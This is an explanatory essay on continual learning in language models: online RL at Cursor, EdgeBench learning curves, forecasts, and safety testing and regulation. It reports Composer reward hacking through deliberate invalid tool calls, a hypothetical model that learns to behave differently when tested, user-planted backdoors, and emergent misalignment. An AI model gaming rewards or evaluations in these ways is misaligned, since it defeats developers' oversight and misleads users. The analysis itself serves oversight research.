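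Dorovatas and colleagues present a framework and a research agenda, so the benefit of the whole system is still a prediction. They fault an earlier attempt to combine retrieval with periodic fine-tuning because its memory covered only single conversations and grew with no principled way to forget, and because it was tested on a fixed dataset instead of a changing stream. Their own system would also have to retain what it learned through many training phases in a row, and O'Neill's models lost a large part of what they had learned after only twenty small updates. Training less often on a large, mixed store of memories should be safer than training on one fact at a time, but it would still need testing over many rounds.

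The hardest part is deciding where to store each piece of information. Dorovatas and colleagues say that designers could write the rules for storing, retrieving and consolidating memories, or the model could learn them. They treat a model's ability to manage its own learning as a separate research problem.

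## Whether more use makes a model predictably better

Learning after release is a new axis of scaling only if more use makes a model more capable, at a rate its developer can forecast. Even a system that divides its lessons perfectly between notes and weights could stop improving after a month. Supporters of notes and regular retraining expect use to help mainly by filling the notes and supplying data for the next version. Those who want a different way of learning expect a model to learn very little from each hour of use.

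Under the test given earlier, an axis of scaling needs an input that can be increased, a predictable gain and a bearable cost. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 meets some of these conditions, but no single result meets all three for learning in the weights.

### Training on users' reactions

Cursor's products are the clearest example of weights that change with use. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jain and two colleagues explain how the company turns these key presses into training. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Then

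average reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further ones.

Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded suggestions more likely, but the calculation is valid only for suggestions from the model's current version. So after each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it before the next update. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, with Tab handling over 400 million requests a day.

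The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same amount of coding, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps programmers, but it doesn't show that the model had become better at programming.

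Composer is a larger Cursor model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its training cycle. Software in the editor records how users respond to the model, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, then tests the new version, including on its own coding benchmark. If it finds no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version, or checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours.

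In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of users, training Composer 1.5 this way increased the share of its edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error.

Effects this small are hard to detect without many users. If programmers normally keep 70% of the model's edits, a rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 71.6%. Distinguishing that difference from chance takes roughly 6,500 edits in each group, and more if many of them come from the same people. The bookkeeper, at ten reports a day, would need more than two years to produce enough reports for one group. Jackson and colleagues also find that the training signal is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress.

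Composer's gains outlast the session and reach every user, unlike those in most laboratory experiments on learning after release. But Jackson and colleagues don't show how the gains depend on the amount of use. They plot the model's training score over successive checkpoints without giving a formula for it, and the score measures the same thing that training rewards. Cursor could look for a scaling law by training copies of one checkpoint on feedback from 1%, 10% and 100% of its users, then comparing them on new tasks.

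Reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted, makes such a law less likely to hold. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward before the rate of editing collapsed.

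Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are waiting for the work, and that each attempt exposes a fault that engineers can fix. That is reasonable, but engineers had to find both faults here. More use would not have removed either, and further training on the same reward would have made the model worse.

Even at Cursor, live use provides only part of the training. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, calls learning from live users "pretty inefficient". Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied much of the infrastructure, describes live training as the "cherry on top". A simulated task lets the model make 16 or 128 attempts from the same prompt, while a live request usually gives it one. If 15 of 16 attempts fix a bug, comparing them shows that the task was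 easy and that the one failure deserves attention. A single success can't show this. Bad attempts also annoy users, and a model has to be good before anyone will use it, so live training can't build one from scratch.

Cursor's product announcements attribute the larger improvements to inputs that a developer can buy without having any users. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor made that model by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained base. *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions harder tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and a form of context distillation that inserts a hint at the point where the model went wrong.

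### Keeping up with change

Frequent updates can help without making a model better and better. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, daily reinforcement-learning updates raised the click rate. *InitGen* (2026), which covers suggestions that an assistant offers before the user asks for anything, reports that daily updates raised the click rate by 20.1%.

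Both papers attribute the benefit to keeping up with current behaviour. If tastes change every week, a daily update might raise the click rate from 10% to 12% and then hold it there for years, because what the model learns replaces what has gone out of date. Stopping the updates would lose the gain, but doubling the number of users might add almost nothing. If the scaling claim is right, the rate would keep rising as the model gained experience. A test that compares updating with not updating can't distinguish these two cases.

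Using the same feedback better can also help about as much as getting fresh feedback. In *InitGen*, changing how much each piece of feedback counted raised the click rate by 19.6%, almost as much as daily updating did.

Conversations are harder to learn from than clicks. As *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out, one reply from a user may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. If the bookkeeper writes "no, April", the software has to determine whether the correction applies to this report, her firm or every firm. This complicates any scaling law, because a model might learn less from a thousand clicks than from one careful correction, which leaves use without a unit as convenient as the token is for pretraining.

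*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how the gains might compound. A developer releases a model, extracts lessons from records of its work, trains them into the weights, and releases it again. The better model produces better records, which contain better lessons, in what the paper calls a "virtuous cycle". But later rounds can still bring smaller gains. If each round removed a tenth of the remaining errors, the first ten rounds would remove 65% of the original errors and the next ten only 23%.

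### A scaling curve with fixed weights

The closest thing to a scaling law for experience comes from *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test from the Chinese company ByteDance. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours for each. A model works on a task for at least 12 hours, running its own checks and submitting versions to a hidden judge, which returns scores or comments. Five models made three attempts at each task, for a total of roughly 38,000 hours.

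Progress on any one task was uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, however, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The curve accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores (R² = 0.998). The table shows some of those scores, out of 100.

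| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Most of the gain came early. A log-sigmoid curve drawn through Opus 4.8's published scores levels off at about 54 or 55, so another 12 hours would add less than two points. Zhu and colleagues caution that S_max describes the range they measured and may not be an absolute limit.

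An R² of 0.998 is less remarkable here because a best score can never fall and averaging hundreds of runs removes most of the irregularity. Many smooth curves would fit such data well. Three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. Prediction is a harder test. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours forecast the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point, which is a good result, although the scores rose by only a few points over that period. The same kind of curve also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks.

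Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation in which a task consists of many small parts, and finishing one part makes related parts easier. If x is the share of the attainable score that the model has reached, then

rate of progress in log t = β × x × (1 − x)

Progress depends on both how much is finished and how much remains, so it is slow at the start and at the end. The law uses the logarithm of time because each step up in difficulty is supposed to multiply the searching needed. The researchers expect the law to fail on tasks where one missing idea blocks everything else. Wiles's proof might be such a task.

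The models ran in the ordinary coding tools Codex and Claude Code. They kept what they learned in their context windows and in files, and their weights did not change. Zhu and colleagues class this as in-context learning and contrast it with reinforcement learning. Their law is therefore evidence that learning in context can improve predictably, which supports relying on context and notes at least as much as it supports updating weights.

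Accumulated experience did matter, though. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run. It scored 36.1 when it started afresh every two hours and kept only its best result, so extra chances to get lucky don't fully explain the continuous run's score. A longer context window also helped, even though the model could save files. On 42 tasks, the score after 12 hours was 4.4 points higher with a window of one million tokens than with one of 200,000.

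*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed doubles about every three months. It measures learning speed as the points a model gains in two hours on 18 tasks that the tested models found about equally hard at first. That gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The increase came from developers training new models, so it isn't a gain from use. It suggests that regular retraining is making models much better at learning in context, although a generally more capable model would also gain more in two hours.

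Hours of work pass the three-part test because developers can buy them, at a price many will pay, and the average gain is predictable. But each run begins from the same starting point, so the experiments don't show that finishing one task makes a model better at the next. A firm would want that kind of improvement from a model that had worked there for a year.

### A shared store of experience

*Experience Scaling* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system whose lessons do carry over. A model condenses records of its work into short pieces of text. A server sorts these by topic, merges similar ones and makes them available to other copies of the model. When a new question arrives, a keyword search finds relevant pieces and adds them to the prompt. Yin and colleagues say the system avoids changing the model's parameters, so this too is scaling without learning in the weights.

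Their tests used Llama 3 and exam questions. On new high-school biology questions, stored experience improved accuracy by 4.6% over the plain model and by 3% over a store of unprocessed records. In a second test, several copies repeatedly answered questions from the same subject and shared what they stored. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off as the store became saturated.

More experience could also make the model's answers worse, because repetitive entries got in the way of useful ones when the store grew without maintenance. Merging similar entries improved accuracy by up to 25% in one subject, but merging too many removed necessary detail, and in college biology the full store did better than the merged one. These results show that the amount stored is a poor measure of how much a system has learned. Yin and colleagues call experience a new dimension of scaling, but they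 fit no scaling law and tested only a narrow set of school and college questions.

Changing the weights might still help a model use its notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares updates to the context and to the weights under the same conditions, and concludes that reinforcement learning can refine how agents use retained experience. If so, learning through context and learning through weights should be studied together, and a scaling law for one might depend on how much of the other a system has.

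### A thousand times as many copies

Patel, who argued for pooling what many copies learn, also expects diminishing returns from adding copies. In his December 2025 essay, he imagines AI consultants learning on the job. Each of the first thousand learns a great deal, but the next thousand learn less, and he doubts the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the returns followed a power law in the number of copies.

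A simple calculation shows why later copies add less. If a situation comes up in a fraction q of jobs, the chance that at least one of N jobs includes it is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If an unusual tax problem affects one job in 100,000, the chance that a model has seen it at least once is about 1% after a thousand jobs, 63% after 100,000 and almost 100% after a million. Further jobs mostly help with even rarer situations. Mistakes in those situations can be very serious, but they account for few of the mistakes that users see. Seeing a problem once may also not be enough to learn it, given how many examples current training needs.

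Patel doesn't estimate how steep the power law would be. Suppose a model's error rate falls as N to the power −0.1, and one copy learning alone would make mistakes on 20% of tasks.

| Copies pooling what they learn | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 1 million | about 5% |
| 1 billion | about 2.5% |

A thousandfold increase in copies halves the error rate, because 1,000 to the power −0.1 is about 0.5. Doubling the copies from one million to two million lowers the error rate only from 5% to 4.7%. This would still be a good scaling law, since a developer could predict every step, but even modest improvements would require many more copies. In the earlier pretraining example, with an exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in model size was enough to halve the part of the error that depended on it.

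Unlike compute, use is also limited by how much work there is for models to do. A company that already has a million copies at work would need a billion for the next halving, and there may not be enough work for them. With a steeper exponent, the next halving would take far fewer copies, so the case for pooling depends heavily on the exponent's value, which would have to be measured in experiments.

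### The cost of separate weights

Separate weights would keep one firm's lessons, such as the April rule, apart from everyone else's, but the cost of running those weights depends on how many requests share them.

To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. It can use one reading for many requests at once, provided they all use the same weights. Roughly,

cost per token = R / B + C

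where R is the cost of reading the weights, B is the number of requests in the batch, and C is the cost of the calculations for one request. With a small batch, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

Suppose that R/B and C are equal at 2,400 simultaneous requests, roughly the batch size that Patel estimated for DeepSeek V3 in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. The cost per token is then 2C. A firm of 100 people who each keep five AI agents busy would produce 500 simultaneous requests, and serving its own weights would cost about 2.9 times as much per token. At 240 requests, it would cost 5.5 times as much. For one request at a time, the formula gives about 1,200 times, but the true figure would be lower because DeepSeek V3 uses only part of its weights for any one token, and the rest needn't be read for a lone request.

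A medium-sized firm might still find its own weights worthwhile if they saved enough work. The bookkeeper would need an adapter, which would avoid most of this cost if it could hold what the model learned about her firm.

Storing and moving separate versions is a smaller problem. Composer 2's weights take up about a terabyte, but Dzhulgakov says in the Sequoia Capital interview that a single training step changes only some of them. Sending just the changes can reduce the data by a factor of about 20. That makes frequent updates practical, but it doesn't make small batches more efficient.

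Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A single organisation would supply fewer reactions to learn from and fewer requests to spread the cost over, so large customers would again have the advantage.

### What use would give the leading company

If use makes models better, the company with the most users might pull further ahead. Under the hypothetical power law, a rival with half as much use would make about 7% more errors, and one with a tenth as much about 26% more. Both leads are useful, but a new release can outweigh the smaller one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and its average score after 12 hours on *EdgeBench* was 48.4, up from its predecessor's 39.3.

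Patel argued in December 2025 that the first company to make progress on continual learning would not come to dominate the market. He expected the first version to be partial, and rivals to work out how it was done and improve on it. Earlier advantages that companies hoped would compound, such as user engagement and synthetic data, had done very little to reduce competition. By August 2026 he was putting more weight on the returns to being ahead. The two positions are compatible if those returns grow, but more slowly than rivals can copy the leader.

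Patel's other argument does not depend on a scaling law. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he points out that a programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code without losing anything by switching. Once a model has learned a firm's work, replacing it would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience, so the supplier could charge more. He also expects AI companies to subsidise customers who let them train on difficult work, and perhaps to refuse their best models to those who don't.

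This kind of lock-in only requires the model to improve for one customer, and it is stronger when the learning is stored in the weights. A firm can easily move notes to another model if the old supplier lets it export them, but it can't easily move learning in the weights. The method that people like Patel prefer would therefore also make customers more dependent on their supplier.

Cursor's history so far fits the more cautious view of how much use can improve a model. Tab was already handling hundreds of millions of requests a day in 2025, yet Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, another company's open model. For its next model, Cursor turned to SpaceXAI for a training run from scratch with ten times the total compute. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30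 November. Its terminal tool now also supports models from Anthropic and Google, so learning from users has not yet given the company a model that lets it do without its rivals' models.

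## What forecasters expect, and what testing and oversight would allow

Cursor's experience suggests that models improve slowly from use, but AI forecasts can shift by years depending on when forecasters expect models to get much better at learning this way. In June 2025, Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, roughly agreed on when AI would manage long computer tasks, but their estimates of when it would learn on the job were four years apart.

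### Dates for learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel made two forecasts, each with a date he considered an even bet. By 2028, an AI could do a small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including emailing people for missing invoices. It could do this without remembering what it learned from earlier work. By 2032, an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, knows his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

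Patel saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to current models, but he thought seven years was long enough to find one, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He based his 2032 date on that judgment rather than on a technical trend. He also expected the rapid growth in training compute to end by about 2030, after which a breakthrough in any given year would become less likely. Because 2032 falls after that point, he leaves a lot of room for much later dates.

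Patel thought that if all AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But once models can learn on the job, he expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". This would come from copies of a model pooling what they learn at work, whereas in the more familiar kind of intelligence explosion, AI systems in a laboratory design better successors.

In a reply included in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's response to the essay, Kokotajlo gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer in early 2028 and then to speed up AI research so much that an advance which seemed likely in 2032 would come later in 2028. The four-year gap therefore comes mostly from disagreement about automated research, and very little from disagreement about how hard continual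 learning is.

Mowshowitz was inclined to bet against both of Patel's dates because he thought the obstacles were smaller than Patel did. He pointed out that a doctor trains for years at great expense, while hardly anyone has put comparable effort into preparing a model for one job. Companies have little reason to do so as long as a better general model is always about to arrive.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei was optimistic too. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (30 July 2025), he said there was perhaps some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He expected scale and a slightly different way of thinking to solve it. He did not describe the evidence, but he said that reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, and that reinforcement learning had overcome it. He also thought the problem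 was less important than Patel did, saying that ten million Nobel prizewinners who could never read another textbook would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology.

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. He guessed that an AI able to edit Patel's videos was one to three years away. The editor he described would study Patel's old interviews and past edits, read audience comments on them, and ask the staff questions. All of this is learning in context, and one of Amodei's proposals for continual learning itself was a longer context window. A model might therefore edit Patel's videos well by 2029 without any change to its weights. Amodei's forecast would then be right, but the result would be evidence for those who favour context and notes over weight updates.

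Other forecasters expect progress to take longer. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed continual learning among several missing abilities that he said would take about a decade to work through, according to a quotation on Willison's weblog. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he thought a version as good as a person's might take another five to ten years.

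### The prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made a bolder prediction, according to Transformer: that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The public evidence up to the end of November does not support this. Cursor's Composer, the clearest commercial example, updates every few hours, but its published gains from users' reactions are only a few per cent. In August, Patel still described continual learning as a future development.

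The research that made news in November was also at an early stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that edited some of its own weights without training. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported for that set-up. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

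Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, trains models on generated articles and questions about invented future events, Inc. Russia reports. Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly with Synapse, compared with 54% with another method. Synapse was sometimes worse than an ordinary database search at exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and the researchers have not yet tested whether it can continuously learn real news.

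"Satisfying" is a loose standard, and a company could claim to have met it with a good memory feature. *Prosaic Continual Learning* made a more modest forecast, that learning through notes would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". That forecast looks safer, since the main assistants already keep notes.

### If a working method arrived suddenly

If the missing idea could turn up at any time, we can infer little about the next predicted date from a missed one. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that the limitation might last until somebody found a "magic trick". The effect could then be abrupt, because companies already have the chips, the users and the records of past work. Forecasters use the term "overhang" for resources that accumulate before anyone has found the method that would use them.

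Ryan Greenblatt's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives numbers for the computing part of this overhang. He estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon:

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

An AI that learned as efficiently as the best people, using the same amount of computation, would very quickly become far more capable than any of them. Greenblatt takes this as a reason to doubt that the first working methods will be so efficient. Models will either still need more examples than people do or need more computation for each example. If each example took 1,000 times as much computation, the same training run would cover only about three human lifetimes of learning.

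Patel expects models to become much more valuable once they can learn properly, but he expects plenty of warning. Laboratories have an incentive to release new methods quickly, so a flawed early version should come first. He compares this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which laboratories are still improving. But the warning could be short. Mowshowitz estimates that OpenAI took only about four months to turn a convincing idea into o1, its first reasoning model.

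The experiments so far suggest that continual learning is more likely to arrive gradually than suddenly. Self-distillation, sparse memory fine-tuning and varied training examples each reduce part of the problem, but none removes it. Adoption would also take time if the successful method needed a new architecture. A company could apply a new form of fine-tuning to its existing model within weeks, but the full form of a design like HOPE would require a new pretraining run.

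### Frequent retraining in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes gradual progress towards continual learning that does not depend on a sudden discovery. In Kokotajlo's summary, given in his reply to Patel, developers fine-tune the model again every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. This clumsy process begins in early 2027, and better methods replace it around the middle of the year.

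Cursor already updates Composer more often than that, so the schedule is realistic. It is less clear that hundreds of such updates would add up to a much more capable model. After only twenty updates, O'Neill's small model answered fewer than half of the questions about its earlier facts correctly. A large lab could do better by mixing old data with new, but it would still have to show that the hundredth update helped as much as the first. By June 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028.

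### Learning in a data centre or in the world

Kokotajlo's dates assume that automated research would soon produce AI that is good at almost everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that it would not. He thinks that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the material to practise on does not exist. The internet has plenty of advice about running a company but very few records of the steps someone took to run one. He says that Claude can write well about strategy for the board game Dominion but is not much good at playing it.

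Better sample efficiency would not solve this, because even a perfect learner learns nothing without examples. Reed doubts that simulations would help either, because automated researchers could not judge success at a task they did not yet understand, and customers reveal what they want only when offered something. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so an AI that improved itself in isolation might raise its test scores without becoming more competent. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test.

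Reed considers the objection that automated researchers could build an excellent continual learner, which would then learn everything else outside the data centre. He replies that the automated researchers could not tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers this objection by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm trained networks to master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Similarly, the transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Researchers could therefore develop a learning algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as an online game or an old government computer system, and keep whatever transferred.

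Such a learner would need no more experience of a job than a person does. If 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, they would give it about 333 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion in research.

Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. New techniques would also lack the huge body of human writing that explains today's methods, so AI might at first understand its own techniques less well than those invented by humans. Forethought expects such problems to slow the intelligence explosion, though probably by no more than a factor of two. Companies might also refuse to share their data, or share it only to train a model that nobody else could use. Either would make learning slower than if they pooled their data.

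Reed and Forethought agree that a model needs exposure to a job before it can do it well, but disagree about how much. Forethought is right that learning algorithms transfer better than trained networks. There are also early signs that AI can work on the learning process itself. According to The Rio Times, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But a maths test can be marked automatically, and how well a learning method works depends on the kind of feedback it gets. In the comparison on Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning coped with checkable facts but got worse when the reward came from noisy share prices. A learning method chosen for its success on digital tasks with clear feedback could have the same weakness.

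Recordings also have limits, since they show what other people did, not what would have happened if the AI had acted. Four months of recordings from 1,000 bookkeepers would include many year-ends, because firms' financial years end in different months, but they might not include the one at our bookkeeper's firm. Forethought accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the only person who has them.

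Patel, Kokotajlo and Amodei each give a date for continual learning, though Amodei's is rough and he thinks most of the economic effect could come without it. AI 2027 makes it a stage in its scenario. Some forecasts don't represent it as a separate factor. Karpathy's estimate of a decade covers a list of missing abilities. Forethought's analysis treats an efficient learner as a product of automated research, and uses past improvements in software to estimate how fast that research would go. Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman programmer relies partly on the growing length of the tasks that models can complete. That trend would reflect a new way of learning only once the new method had begun to affect the results.

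### Tests of a model that keeps changing

These forecasts are mostly about when a method will work. A company also has to decide whether a model that keeps learning is safe to release, and today's safety tests assume that the model stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this is a problem. A government institute tests a model, M, and writes a report, which is useful because the company then releases the same M. If M learns from its users, they will soon be using updated versions, M′ and then M″, that nobody has tested.

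The article imagines a programming assistant called CodeBot. Legitimate conversations with security researchers could teach it how to exploit software flaws. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction might gradually stop refusing anyone. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. All of this could happen without an attacker. Later updates could also overwrite what CodeBot learned about refusing dangerous requests, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else.

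According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that machine learning students are taught to regard mixing training with testing as "almost a sin", and that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. The 2025 keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* extends the concern to alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, because many alignment methods also assume a single, static base model.

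A model with fixed weights can also behave differently after it has built up months of notes that its testers never saw, so the contrast with current models is less sharp than the Oxford article suggests. Notes are easier to correct than weights, but someone has to find the harmful note first.

### Attacks, leaks and unintended lessons

Users could also corrupt a model on purpose. In his August 2026 predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks how a company that pools what its model learns from different users could stop them from planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave in response to a particular trigger. To plant one in an ordinary model, an attacker has to get material into its training data before release. If the model learns from use, the attacker could do it as a customer and check daily whether it was working.

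Private information could also leak out of the model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of training passages word for word from GPT-2, including names and contact details. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document each. A shared model that trained on the bookkeeper's sessions might therefore repeat a client's figures to another firm, and deleting the original conversation would not remove them from the weights.

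Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from both the code and the apparent intention behind it.

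Those examples were uniform and chosen to be bad, while feedback from real users is mixed, so ordinary use would probably have a weaker effect. But live feedback can also consistently reinforce bad behavior, as it did with Composer's invalid tool calls.

### Tests, rollback and inspections

A company can test each update before releasing it, as Cursor does for coding ability, but these tests could miss slow drift. Suppose a model refuses 99% of a certain kind of dangerous request, and each daily update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, detecting one day's change would take more than 160,000 test requests for each version. After 40 days the rate would be 95%, and about 280 requests for each version would be enough to detect the difference from the original. Testers therefore need to compare each update with the version that passed the full evaluation,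 not only with the previous day's. They also need to keep their tests out of the training data, or the model may learn to pass them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it if it drifts further. KL divergence is one possible measure of drift, but it only partly predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models. It could also miss a backdoor, which might leave almost every answer unchanged until the trigger appeared.

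Another proposal is to separate the parts of a model that hold its safety training from the parts that learn. Adapters already leave the main weights unchanged, but they change the model's behavior, so freezing the safety training would not guarantee that it still had any effect. Researchers might also monitor the model's internal workings. If they knew which 50 features produced refusals, for instance, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. According to the article, mature tools for this do not exist yet.

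When a problem gets through, the company can go back to an earlier version of the model, whose behaviour it has already tested. Doing so cannot undo a leak, and the model loses everything useful it has learned since that version. It also works only if the company can tell when the problem began, which is a good reason to keep detailed logs of what each update taught the model.

The self-editing model's developers want a person to approve every new version. A person could do this every few hours, but would have to rely on test results, because nobody can read the meaning of a change in the weights. Patel suggests that governments inspect AI companies every month or quarter instead of mainly before release. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, a monthly inspector would see about one version in 144, and a quarterly inspector about one in 440. Inspections would be good at finding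 slow drift but would often miss a fault that lasted a few days, so they would have to supplement the company's own tests.

### Whether to write the rules now

Patel also argues that it would be a mistake to lock in safety regulation now, because we don't know what the technology will look like in a year. This is a good argument against a law that relies entirely on one test between training and release. It is much weaker against duties to keep logs, report incidents and test again after important changes, which would make sense whether or not a model's weights change after release. The inspections Patel prefers would probably also need a law to give inspectors access.

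Waiting to regulate also has a drawback. He himself predicts that companies will feel pressure to release their best models sooner, so regulators would be writing their first rules when every week of delay put a company further behind its competitors.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already provides for systems that keep learning after release. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, a provider has to repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes that result from this continued learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance, as part of the first assessment. Article 15 requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from.

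The Oxford article is therefore only partly right that the Act assumes a clear line between development and deployment. But the Act's exception may not fit a language model that learns from anyone. A provider can specify in advance how its model will learn and which tests it must keep passing, but not what millions of users will teach it.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Guidelines published by the European Commission in 2025 treat further training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a nightly update would not create a new model, and the provider's duties would continue. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. An adapter for the bookkeeper's firm would use far less, but it could still change how the model behaves.

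Strict testing would also limit how often a model could learn. If every update needed a full evaluation that took two weeks, the model would learn in two-week batches, which is close to regular retraining, and the bookkeeper would wait at least two weeks for the April rule to reach the weights. Companies could release small updates after a short test and save the full evaluation for large ones, but they would need a reliable way to tell them apart. Counting the changed weights would not be enough, since GPT-6 Astra greatly changed a model's maths score by editing fewer than one weight in 6,000.
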